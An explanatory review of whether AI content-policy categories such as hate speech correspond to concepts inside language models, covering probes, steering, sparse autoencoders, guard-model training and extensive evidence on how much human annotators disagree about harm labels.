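# Do content-policy categories match the concepts language models represent internally?

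## Policy categories, labels and internal concepts

A content policy is a set of written rules about what people may post on a platform, or what an AI system may help them with. Most policies divide harmful material into policy categories, which are classes of content that a rule names and treats alike, such as hate speech or tailored financial advice. An organisation's or dataset's full list of categories is its taxonomy. Companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline requests that fall under a category. They also run guard models to detect prompts and responses that break the policy.

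Training adjusts the billions of numbers in a language model until the model predicts text well, and nobody decides in advance which distinctions those numbers will capture. They may capture all of a policy's distinctions, only some of them, or others that no policy writer thought of. This matters because companies have begun to monitor models' internal states. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) describes probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal state as input, as a standard tool for real-time monitoring. If a probe meant to detect hate speech detects something slightly different, the company is enforcing a slightly different rule from the one it wrote.

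### From a written rule to a training label

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of a taxonomy built at the chip company Nvidia, with 12 core categories and 9 finer ones. The rule for one core category, "Hate/Identity Hate", has a "should not" list that covers demeaning statements about people because of characteristics such as religion or disability, encouragement of discrimination, slurs, and, much more broadly, offensive text that causes others grief, anger or fear. Its "can" list allows information about discrimination, discussion of historical events, and text that talks about hate without inciting it. A novel in which a racist character uses a slur breaks the ban on slurs but arguably fits the exemption for text that talks about hate, so people could disagree about whether the rule allows it.

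Ghosh and colleagues also chose to separate Harassment from Hate, partly to match their organisation's values and partly because some customers might want to moderate one without the other. Their Harassment rule still covers singling people out for their race or religion.

Annotators, who are people or in some datasets models, then label content under the policy, unlike moderators, who enforce rules on a live platform. Twelve annotators worked on AEGIS2.0, and at least three labelled each item. They had instructions to pick the smallest set of categories that fit, to judge by context and intent instead of single words, and to notice whether a text made them uncomfortable. When unsure, they could choose "Needs Caution". They agreed about 74% of the time.

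Suppose two of three annotators mark a post as hate and the third marks it safe. The rater fraction, the share of annotators who put the item in the category, is 2/3. A majority vote turns that into "unsafe", so the training label no longer shows the disagreement. Annotators' doubt was also lost when Ghosh and colleagues trained their guard model, because they counted every item with a majority label of "Needs Caution" as safe. There were 3,840 of these, about 13% of the 29,048 items that people labelled.

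Ghosh and colleagues trained some versions of the guard model with the full "should not" and "can" lists in its instructions, and others with only the category names. When the training data included examples of refusals, the average F1 score was 0.812 with the full rules and 0.813 with only the names. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed violations and false alarms.) The researchers suspect that the underlying model, Llama 3.1 8B, already had enough world knowledge to understand a hazard from its topic. If so, what the guard model applies under the name "hate" came much more from its earlier training on ordinary text than from the rule. But the score only measures how well the model separates safe content from unsafe, so it can't show whether the model separates hate from harassment where the policy does.

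Developers also use policy categories to train chat models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching reasoning models the text of safety specifications so that they can reason about the rules before answering. In *STAR-1* (2025), researchers applied the same idea to open models. They wrote a policy for each of eight categories, sorted instructions into the categories, and attached the matching policy to each of about 41,000 instruction-category pairs. A request for help writing a deceptive email to steal banking details was placed under "Privacy/Personal Data", although the Nvidia taxonomy has a category for fraud and deception that would fit it at least as well.

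### Looking inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token, called an activation. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, has 28 layers, and each activation has 3,584 numbers. A direction is another vector in the same space, along which some property appears to vary. For example, if activations for hateful posts lie further along a direction than activations for harmless posts, it is a candidate direction for hate.

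To test whether a property can be read from a model's activations, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For hate speech, they would train the probe on labelled posts and test it on posts left out of training. The simpler of the two probes that Wu and Wei test uses only the activation at the last token of the prompt, at one layer.

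Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive item above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With an AUROC of 0.9, a random hateful post scores higher than a random harmless one nine times in ten. AUROC can therefore be misleading about category boundaries. If the test set is mostly clear cases, AUROC can be close to 1 even when the probe is wrong about nearly every borderline post.

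A cruder way to get a direction is the difference of means. Average the activations over one set of texts, average them over a contrasting set, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{a}(\text{hateful}) - \bar{a}(\text{harmless})$$

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) gives a worked case, in which researchers subtracted activations for non-altruistic answers from those for altruistic ones at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. Once they have a direction, researchers can try steering, which means adding it to the activations while the model writes:

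$$\tilde{a} = a + \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), adding an "arbiter" direction to a reasoning model made it stop deliberating once it had committed to a solution.

Studies of harm use a few special directions. The general harm direction comes from harmful and harmless prompts pooled over all categories. The refusal direction separates prompts a model declines from prompts it answers. The two need not coincide, since models sometimes decline harmless requests and answer harmful ones. A category residual is what remains of a category's direction after removing its component along the general harm direction. If g is the general harm direction scaled to length 1, the residual for category c is

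$$r_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot g)\,g$$

For example, if activations had only two numbers, the harm direction g could be (1, 0), the hate direction (3, 1) and the privacy direction (3, −1). The hate and privacy directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, even though they share only the harm component. Removing that component leaves residuals of (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

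Probes and differences of means require the researcher to choose a category in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns without labels. An SAE is a second network that learns to express each of the language model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large learned set. For example, a French sentence that ends in a question mark might activate one feature for French and another for question marks. Researchers name the features afterwards by reading the texts that activate them. People also use "feature" for other internal units that might carry one concept, such as a single neuron.

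This research requires access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open models, often with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The findings may therefore not carry over to the strongest closed models.

### Three strengths of correspondence

The claim that a model "has" the category of hate speech can be weak or strong. The weakest version is that the category is readable, meaning that a probe can recover the annotators' labels from activations on new text. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields use the word "representation", separates internal states that merely carry information from states that carry it in a usable format. Its example is the retina, whose signals contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them a great deal before a simple readout could do so. Researchers commonly treat success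 with a linear probe as a sign that information is in a usable format.

A category that a probe can read from a model's internal representations may still not be distinct. A probe that separates hateful posts from harmless ones could be responding to harm in general, and it might do just as well on threats. Hate is distinct only if its internal representation differs from those of the other categories. One can test this by checking whether a probe can tell hate from harassment, or by comparing residuals. Baker and colleagues have no level for distinctness, but it matters here because the purpose of a taxonomy is to divide harm into categories.

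The third claim is that the model's behaviour depends on the representation. Baker and colleagues point out that information can be relevant and easy to decode yet have no effect on what the system does. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) goes further, stating that probes cannot directly measure causal properties. Experiments on Othello-GPT, a small model that predicts moves in the board game Othello, provide better evidence. Probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations, but *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that a probe might rely on information that the model doesn't use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) recounts how researchers therefore altered the activations to "flip" a tile from one player to the other, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

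A tougher test checks both that a model uses a concept and that it keeps the concept distinct from others. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) proposes removing one concept and checking that the model gets worse at that concept and at nothing else. The models in that study failed this test. For hate speech, a model would pass if it stopped recognising hateful requests after the removal but still declined to write phishing emails.

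These strengths aren't strictly ordered. A model could base all its refusals on a representation of general harm, which wouldn't show that it represents any single policy category. It could also have a distinct direction for hate that it doesn't use.

### How a match can fail

One category may be spread over several internal concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that learns features for commas, full stops and question marks, but none for punctuation in general. By analogy, an SAE might learn one feature for antisemitism and another for contempt towards disabled people, but none for hate speech in general. *AlignSAE* (2025) measured this spread for simple relations between things and found that an ordinary SAE used hundreds to thousands of features per concept.

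A subtler version is absorption, where a general feature fails to activate on cases that a more specific feature covers. A "hate speech" feature, for example, might not activate on antisemitic posts. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) attributes this to SAE training, which penalises activating the general and specific features together. So some of the fragmentation probably comes from the SAE rather than the language model, and a missing "hate speech" feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

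Several categories may also share one internal concept. For example, a model could represent hate, harassment and threats all as something like hostility. This may not be visible in the model's outputs. Ghosh and colleagues report that their guard model names the right category with accuracy as high as 94%, but they first grouped categories into broad themes, so "Profanity" counts as a correct answer for a post whose true label is hate. A model with a single concept for abusive language could do well on that measure.

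A policy may also draw a boundary that matches no concept inside the model. Ghosh and colleagues also wrote a rule on financial advice, which forbids recommendations tailored to a person's situation but permits general information about investing. Two answers about index funds might differ only in whether they mention the user's salary. A model can represent finance in detail without representing that distinction. Their guard model, given the rule only after training, scored 0.722 on financial advice and 0.895 on medical advice. The lower score would be consistent with a boundary that is harder to find, but the test prompts were synthetic and may have differed in difficulty. A model can also work out the boundary from the rule in its prompt without already having a matching concept.

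The remaining possibility is that the model has an internal concept for which people have no name.

### Do people and models share concepts?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in the Google DeepMind position paper *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that some concepts belong only to humans and others only to machines. Even where the two seem to overlap, they expect careful inspection to reveal differences. For example, a "sentiment neuron" is a single unit in a network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. They would label it "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. Researchers like to find human-looking concepts in networks, and a familiar name makes it easy to stop checking whether the concepts match. The paper proposes coining new words for machine concepts.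 By the same argument, researchers should not assume that a "hate speech direction" in a model matches the human concept of hate speech.

The partial overlap is a premise of the paper, not a finding, and the paper's best examples come from board games. One is the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised top players. Another is a set of chess concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero and then taught to four grandmasters. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so nothing in its training favored human ideas. A language model, by contrast, learns to predict text that people wrote, and it does so better if it tracks the distinctions people make, so it may well learn human categories.

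There is decent evidence that language models' internal representations partly match human categories for everyday things. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from classic psychology experiments. They clustered the items by their internal representations in more than 40 models and compared the clusters with the human categories. Agreement reached about 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Models matched people less well on how typical each item is of its category. People regard a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, for example, but for most models the correlation with such human ratings was below 0.2. We can't assume that harm categories follow the same pattern, but if they do, models would agree with people on clear cases and differ on borderline ones.

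Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that larger models will close the gap by themselves, and reply that superhuman systems should widen it. The data on model size give little support to either view. In Shani and colleagues' comparison, a model with 340 million parameters matched or beat models a hundred times larger. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares what people and 21 language models associate with abstract concepts. Even the strongest models correlate with people at only about 0.33, compared with 0.91 between groups of people, and larger models do not reliably do better. That study measured the models' outputs, not their activations.

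A model that inherited its concept of hate speech from human text would learn the ordinary one, which people use when they argue about hate speech online. The Nvidia category is a drafted rule with a list of exemptions, separated from harassment partly for the convenience of customers. A model could share the ordinary concept completely and still have nothing inside it that changes at the point where the exemptions begin.

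## How much annotators disagree about where a category ends

The twelve annotators who labelled AEGIS2.0 worked from the same written rules and agreed about 74% of the time. Whether that is high depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. For example, two people who label posts at random, each calling 90% of them harmless, would agree on about 82% of the posts.

### Correcting for chance

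Researchers therefore use measures that take lucky agreement into account. A common one is Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement, D_o, is how often two labels on the same item differ. The expected disagreement, D_e, is how often two labels would differ if someone shuffled all the labels among the items.

Suppose two annotators label each of four posts as hate (1) or not (0), and their labels are (1,1), (1,0), (0,0) and (0,0). They differ on one post in four, so D_o is 0.25. D_e is the chance that two labels drawn at random, without replacement, from all eight would differ. Three of the labels are 1s and five are 0s, so the chance of drawing a 1 and then a 0 is 3/8 × 5/7, or 15/56. The chance of drawing them in the opposite order is the same, so D_e is 30/56, or about 0.54. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.25/(30/56), or about 0.53, although the annotators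 agreed on 75% of the posts.

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. By convention, 0.80 or more is high. For ratings on a scale, researchers can weight large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

Alpha can be low even when people nearly always agree. Suppose two annotators check 100 posts for scams. They agree that one is a scam and 96 are fine, but split on the other three. Their raw agreement is 97%, but only five of their 200 labels are "scam", so shuffled labels would match about 95% of the time, and alpha is only about 0.39. They agree on only one of the four posts that either of them flagged. If about half the posts were scams, the same 97% agreement would give an alpha of about 0.94.

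In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators who checked tweets for scams and for adult content had raw agreement above 97% on both. But Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.25 across languages for scams and 0.71 for adult content. The paper attributes the lower kappa for scams to their being rare and harder to label consistently.

Alpha also depends on which items researchers choose. The same annotators would get a high alpha on a mix of death threats and recipes and a low one on a set of edgy jokes, so an alpha of 0.25 on one dataset doesn't measure how vague "hate speech" is in general.

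### Large groups rating the same material

Most safety datasets have three to five annotators per item, which is too few to show how opinion divides. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more ratings per item, on conversations of up to five turns in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. One part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the United States and India. In the other part, 123 American raters all judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers in twelve groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic groups. After they dropped 19 raters for low-quality work, 104 remained, 57 women and 47 men. Nearly half were from Generation Z, so the age bands were not equal in size.

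*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) later reported an alpha of 0.241 for the 350 conversations. Given that alpha and the overall mix of answers, two raters picked at random would disagree on roughly four conversations in ten. Some of that disagreement may be carelessness, since the calculation includes all 123 raters, even the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues dropped.

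There may also be disagreement that this figure doesn't measure. Each rater answered 16 questions about things like harmful content, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. Two raters could therefore agree that a conversation was unsafe but disagree about the category, if one saw bias in it and the other saw misinformation.

Google's safety experts, who write guidelines for raters, also labelled the 350 conversations. Their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. For 30% of the conversations, the experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe, and the reverse happened for only 4%. So even a majority of about a hundred people can have a quite different idea of what counts as unsafe from the people who write the rules.

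In 2021, Deepak Kumar and colleagues published a much larger dataset of ratings of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Xu and colleagues count 107,620 comments and 17,172 annotators in it, with fewer than five ratings per comment on average. Its alpha is 0.272. Agreement about images is no better. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports a reliability of 0.24 for 1,000 pairs of prompts and generated images, each rated by about 30 people.

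Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, looked for prompts that would divide people. They started with 5,692 prompts from a safety benchmark and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each one at eleven levels of harm, from 0 (benign) to 1 (unambiguously harmful). In the set about guns, the level 0 prompt asks about the legal steps for buying one, the level 0.5 prompt asks whether private sales with "no questions asked" are really untraceable, and the level 1 prompt asks for a guide to smuggling. An algorithm picked 150 prompts, 64% of them from levels 0.4 to 0.6, and 100 Americans rated every one from 0 to 100.

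Li and colleagues told their raters to judge by their own values, and the respondents in Kumar's data weren't applying a platform's rules either. These datasets are therefore good evidence of how people's ordinary ideas of harm differ, but weaker evidence of how consistently trained annotators apply a detailed policy.

### Disagreement between communities and inside them

Some disagreement is between the people a post is about and everyone else. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) studied this in *ModelCitizens*, using 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people, and women. The posts came from a collection of machine-written statements about minorities, and the researchers added an invented comment before and after most of them. Six people rated each post from 1 to 5, three from the group it was about (the ingroup) and three from outside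 it (the outgroup).

Ingroup members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than the ingroup to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but they were less sensitive to harm in posts about Asian people. In posts about Jewish people, outsiders saw harm where the ingroup didn't more often than the reverse. The two kinds of disagreement were closer to even in posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. Agreement, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women.

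The 27.5% probably overstates the gap between communities. With only three people on each side, two random groups of three from the same community would also disagree on some posts. The figure also depends on the question. Annotators had to say whether a post would be toxic to the target group, so the outsiders were guessing how other people would react. They might have answered differently if asked whether the post was hateful.

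Suvarna and colleagues treat the ingroup's ratings as the correct ones. This makes most sense if members of a group mostly agree with each other. Two of the same researchers later worked on a study that casts doubt on this, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026). It deals with reclaimed slurs, which are words that a group's enemies used against it and that some members now use with pride or affection. The researchers took 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, an anti-gay slur (the "f-word") and the "b-word" for women. Only members of the community in question annotated them. Agreement was low on every question, as these alphas show:

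| Question | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| What kind of reclamation is it, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Should a moderation model report it if the author belongs to the group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Should a moderation model report it if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

One post joked that women want "a lemonade moment". One annotator took it as a reference to Beyoncé, who made an album called *Lemonade*, and another thought it was nonsense, so they labelled its context differently. In interviews, annotators said their views of the words came from their own past experiences with them.

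The study had only 21 annotators in all. Chance and colleagues recruited them through networks for AI researchers and gave them no training, so some of the disagreement may be about what the questions meant. The alpha of −0.06 for the n-word may also be partly due to the effect described in the scam example. If nearly everyone would report the word when an outsider uses it, there will be few "no" answers, and alpha can be around zero however often people agree. Still, these annotators shared a community and a profession but disagreed about when a slur is hate speech. Recruiting from the affected group gets a company better-informed labels, but not agreement on where the category ends.

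### What demographics can and can't predict

Chen and Lee (2026) published the newest analysis of Kumar's data in *Whose Judgments Count?*. They compared how 16,221 respondents judged the same comments, adjusting for age, education and politics. The probability of wanting a comment removed was 0.33 for women and 0.30 for men. It was 0.39 for Asian respondents, 0.35 for Black respondents and 0.33 for Hispanic respondents, all higher than for white respondents. It was 0.33 for lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents and 0.31 for everyone else.

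Women wanted more comments removed than men did, even though they didn't rate the comments as more toxic. Asian respondents showed the same pattern. Both groups seem to have seen the same amount of harm as others but set a lower threshold for removal.

*Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) also finds group differences. It uses a measure of polarisation that is near 0 when ratings cluster around one value and reaches 1 when annotators split into two equal camps at opposite ends of the scale. In four datasets, including DICES and Kumar's, gender and race consistently accounted for some of the polarisation. The differences were larger between groups that were further apart, such as irreligious and very religious people.

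But average differences like these barely help predict what any one annotator will decide. The gap between women and men is three points, so if half the annotators are women, gender accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in individual decisions. For either gender, the best guess about a random comment is still that the annotator would leave it up.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, an open language model, to predict individual annotators' ratings in five datasets, including DICES. Some versions got only the text, while others also got either the annotator's age, gender, race and education or an ID number. For annotators who had appeared in training, demographics improved predictions a little and the ID improved them much more. Demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone for new annotators.

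The researchers found that the small benefit was largest for annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the dataset. There was no consistent gain for common combinations. So the model had mostly used a description like "Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree" to identify a particular person, rather than learning how such people tend to rate.

The same mix-up can affect ordinary statistics. If a few strict annotators happen to be old, an analysis that ignores individual differences will attribute their strictness to age. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed two datasets of offensive and hateful comments with a model that gives each annotator a personal baseline. No demographic trait had a clear effect by itself in either dataset, although one dataset's creators had reported such effects. Most of the remaining effects came from the text, such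 as how many hateful words it contained. Traits did matter in combination with the text, though, as hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more.

This doesn't refute Chen and Lee, because Maurer and colleagues' method shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero and could easily miss a gap of three percentage points. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that annotators' demographic and psychological traits had significant but small effects. These traits explained 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with combinations of traits, while features of the prompt explained 27%. People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher harm ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones.

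There is some evidence, however, that demographics help predict ratings. Xu and colleagues built a model that uses annotators' demographics to select which of its parts handle each rating, and it outperformed the other models tested on Kumar's data for every demographic group. But the model also learned about individual annotators, and 40% of the annotators in the test had appeared in training, so it is hard to say how much the demographics contributed. On DICES, a language model outperformed it.

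Small average differences still matter when a company adds up thousands of judgements. Chen and Lee simulated moderation by teams of 20 people drawn from the respondents. As the share of men in the team rose from 10% to 90%, the share of women-rated toxicity that the team removed fell from 22.5% to 12%. So a company has good reason to check who its annotators are, even though it can't predict how someone outside the team would label content from their demographic profile.

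### Which items divide people most

People disagree most about content whose category depends on what the writer meant or on how severe the content must be to count. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied 4.3 million decisions by moderators in 24 Reddit communities. In about one case in seven, moderators took opposing actions on the same post or comment. Trolling made up almost 10% of these disputes but about 5% of undisputed cases. Brigading, where users from elsewhere join a discussion as a group, was also more common among the disputes, while spam and bad formatting were more common among undisputed cases.

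The one-in-seven figure isn't comparable with the annotation studies because nearly half of the disputes involved a bot, often one that had removed something a person then restored. A case that only one moderator reviewed also counts as undisputed, even if a colleague would have objected.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found a similar pattern on the social network Bluesky. Two annotators labelled several sets of posts. They agreed on every post in the "safe" set, but disagreed on 120 posts in a "near-moderated" set and 163 in a set that Bluesky had moderated. Most of these disagreements were about rude, intolerant or threatening content. They occurred even though the annotators had already discussed earlier disagreements and refined their guidelines.

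Showing that disagreement is concentrated at the edges of categories is harder, because the argument easily becomes circular. If a borderline post is defined as one that about half the raters put in the category, then raters disagree about borderline posts by definition. PluriHarms partly avoids this, because DeepSeek-V3 assigned the harm levels before anyone rated the prompts. People disagreed most at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One of the divisive prompts asked which objects the academic literature most often mentions in self-harm incidents, which could be a student's question or a dangerous one. Some of the pattern is arithmetic, however, because ratings can differ widely only when their average is well away from 0 and 100.

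PluriHarms measures a single scale of harm, so it can't show what happens between two categories. HateXplain can, because three annotators marked each of its 20,148 social media posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, they disagreed on 68% of the posts labeled "offensive", compared with 51% for hate speech and 36% for normal posts. This is expected if people disagree at the edges of categories, since "offensive" is the middle category and borders both of the others.

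Annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. When one chose "hate speech" and another chose "offensive", their highlights often overlapped and were sometimes identical. They had noticed the same thing in the post but disagreed about whether it amounted to hate speech.

In 57.4% of the disputed test posts, at least one annotator thought the post was normal, so the annotators disagreed about whether it belonged in a harmful category at all. The other 42.6% had only the labels hate and offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude from that share that disagreement is concentrated at the boundary between hate and offensiveness, but the share, though large, is less than half of the disputed posts.

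## Unclear rules, mistakes and different values as sources of disagreement

Suppose 30 of 100 annotators mark a post as hate speech because it contains a reclaimed slur. They may have missed a line in the policy that exempts reclaimed slurs. In that case the category has a sharp boundary, the post is outside it, and a majority vote gives the right label. Or they may believe that the word is hateful whoever uses it. Then there are two categories called "hate speech", each with its own sharp boundary, and the rater fraction of 0.3 only measures the share of annotators who use the stricter one. Or the policy might not cover reclaimed slurs, so that everyone had to guess. Then the category has no boundary at that point until someone adds a rule about reclaimed slurs.

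If annotators disagree only because some made mistakes, there is still one category boundary to look for inside a model. But if their values differ, a probe trained on majority labels learns the majority's category, and a model that perfectly represents the minority's category will seem to misclassify the posts on which the two groups disagree.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) calls mistakes "operational failure", unclear rules "policy ambiguity" and different values "value pluralism". A company can reduce mistakes with better training and quality control, and ambiguity by rewriting the policy. When values differ, it has to decide whose view to follow or how to accommodate several. The researchers admit that ambiguity and differences in values are hard to separate. For example, a rule that a chatbot should encourage "a sense of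 brotherhood" is vague, and anyone who clarifies it must choose whose idea of brotherhood to use.

Xu and Jurgens (2026, *Beyond Consensus*) sort the sources differently, into the data, the task and the annotators, and also distinguish systematic from random variation. This second distinction is easier to test, because a systematic difference should recur whenever the same people see similar posts. Their survey cites research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Annotators this inconsistent will often disagree with each other even if they share the same values.

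Still, error seems to explain only a minority of disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two datasets of preferences between chatbot answers, and that fewer than 25% of those cases were pure error. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers annotate Reddit comments in six languages and found that apparent disagreements often came from defensible readings of the same comment. Neither study had annotators apply a company's policy, though. Errors may be more common under a detailed policy because annotators have more rules to get wrong.

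Some researchers try to separate the sources of disagreement statistically. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to discard noisy labels while keeping disagreements between groups. On synthetic data, this method recovered the correct labels better than traditional aggregation. But demographic traits predict little about how people label harm, so the method could discard a sincere but unusual view as noise. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a diagnostic for whether labels behave as if annotators were all estimating one shared truth or each had a consistent truth of their own.

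### One fixed reading or the annotator's own view

The instructions given to annotators determine whether a disagreement can count as a mistake. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "prescriptive" instructions, under which all annotators apply one fixed reading set out in guidelines, from "descriptive" instructions, under which annotators give their own views.

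If annotators are instructed to apply a fixed reading of the guidelines, disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, and the company should fix either problem. If annotators are asked for their own views, there is no specified answer to check against, so a mistake looks the same as a sincere opinion. Fleiss' kappa can then measure how subjective the task is, but not the quality of the labels.

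Röttger and colleagues' experiment shows how much instructions affect agreement. They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", and its agreement (kappa) was 0.20. The other two groups judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. Kappa was 0.78 in the group that got detailed guidelines and 0.15 in the control group, which got only a short definition. The posts that divided the control group didn't differ systematically from those that divided the first group, so people given only a definition seem to fall back on their own idea of hate speech.

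The guidelines presumably didn't change anyone's values during the experiment. The annotators who followed them set their own values aside, so the kappa of 0.78 shows that people can apply a written boundary fairly consistently, at least on 200 tweets. It doesn't measure whether they agree with where the boundary was drawn. A language model with the ordinary concept of hate speech probably resembles the group that used their own views more than the group with guidelines.

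Many dataset creators don't make clear whether annotators should apply a rule or give their own view. The Nvidia annotators had detailed rules but were also told to notice their own discomfort, which is closer to asking for their own view. When two of them disagreed, one could have made a mistake, or they could have held different opinions. Röttger and colleagues call this an undesirable middle ground, because the labels reflect neither a survey of people's beliefs nor one consistently applied rule.

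Published hate-speech datasets rarely record why annotators disagreed. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 of them and found that 23 report no definition of hate speech. Most reduce several annotators' labels to one. A simple majority decides the label in 48 datasets, and nine drop the disputed items. Only eight settle disagreements in meetings, where annotators could discover that they had read the rule differently.

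### Working out each annotator's rules from their labels

One way to find out why people disagree is to ask them. Wang, Díaz and colleagues did this for AI-generated images in *Just a Strange Pic*, analysing 5,372 comments from annotators about their safety judgements. Oesterling and colleagues object that collecting explanations is expensive and that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. They instead infer each annotator's rules from the labels alone, and call the result an Annotator Policy Model.

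They first built a list of 483 concepts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read the texts in a safety dataset called BeaverTails and listed the words and phrases relevant to safety. They used an embedding model, which turns text into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, to help remove near-duplicates. They then clustered the remaining terms, and GPT-4o named each cluster. For example, "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition".

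Next, the embedding model compares each text with every concept, and a cut-off keeps only the closest matches, about ten per text. Each text is now a row of 483 ones and zeros. The researchers wanted this row to record only what a text contains, such as a mention of a weapon, and to let the annotator decide whether the text is harmful.

Finally, they fit a simple model to each annotator's labels. One version is a logistic regression with no negative weights:

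$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j w_j x_j\Big), \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

Here x_j is 1 if the text contains concept j, w_j is how much that concept matters to the annotator, and σ converts the total into a probability. The baseline b is negative, so a text counts as safe unless its concepts add enough to the total to outweigh b. In the other version, a text is unsafe if it meets any one of a set of rules, each of which requires one concept or several together.

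In an invented example, annotator A's fitted rules are "slur OR threat of violence", and annotator B's are "(slur AND insult aimed at a person) OR threat of violence".

| Post | Concepts present | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a neighbour a slur | slur, insult aimed at a person | unsafe | unsafe |
| Promises to beat up a classmate | threat of violence | unsafe | unsafe |
| Calls a waiter an idiot | insult aimed at a person | safe | safe |
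| Shares a soup recipe | none | safe | safe |
| Quotes a slur from a 1930s newspaper in a history lesson | slur | unsafe | safe |

A and B agree on four posts out of five, and their rules show why they disagree about the history lesson. A objects to any slur, but B objects only to a slur used as an insult. The rules are more informative than an agreement score of 80%, but we can't tell from them whether A overlooked an exemption for history, guessed because the policy had none, or thinks nobody should repeat the word. A's labels, and therefore A's fitted rules, would be the same in all three cases.

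### How well the fitted rules work

Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on labels from five language models, which disagreed with each other on 10% to 20% of the BeaverTails samples. The accuracy above 80% given in the paper's abstract holds for only some of the models. The regression matched the five models' labels 73% to 82% of the time on BeaverTails responses about drugs and weapons, and 74% to 79% of the time on a second dataset, WildGuardMix. Accuracy can also overstate how well a method works if it assumes text is safe. On WildGuardMix, the rule sets caught only 48% to 62% of the responses that the models had labeled unsafe.

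They also planted a known difference by telling GPT-4o to label once as "Alice", who treats weapons as safe, and once as "Bob", who treats drugs as safe. As expected, Alice's fitted model relied on drug concepts and Bob's on weapon concepts. This is an easy test, however, because Alice and Bob disagree about whole topics, while real annotators are more likely to differ over something like quotation or tone.

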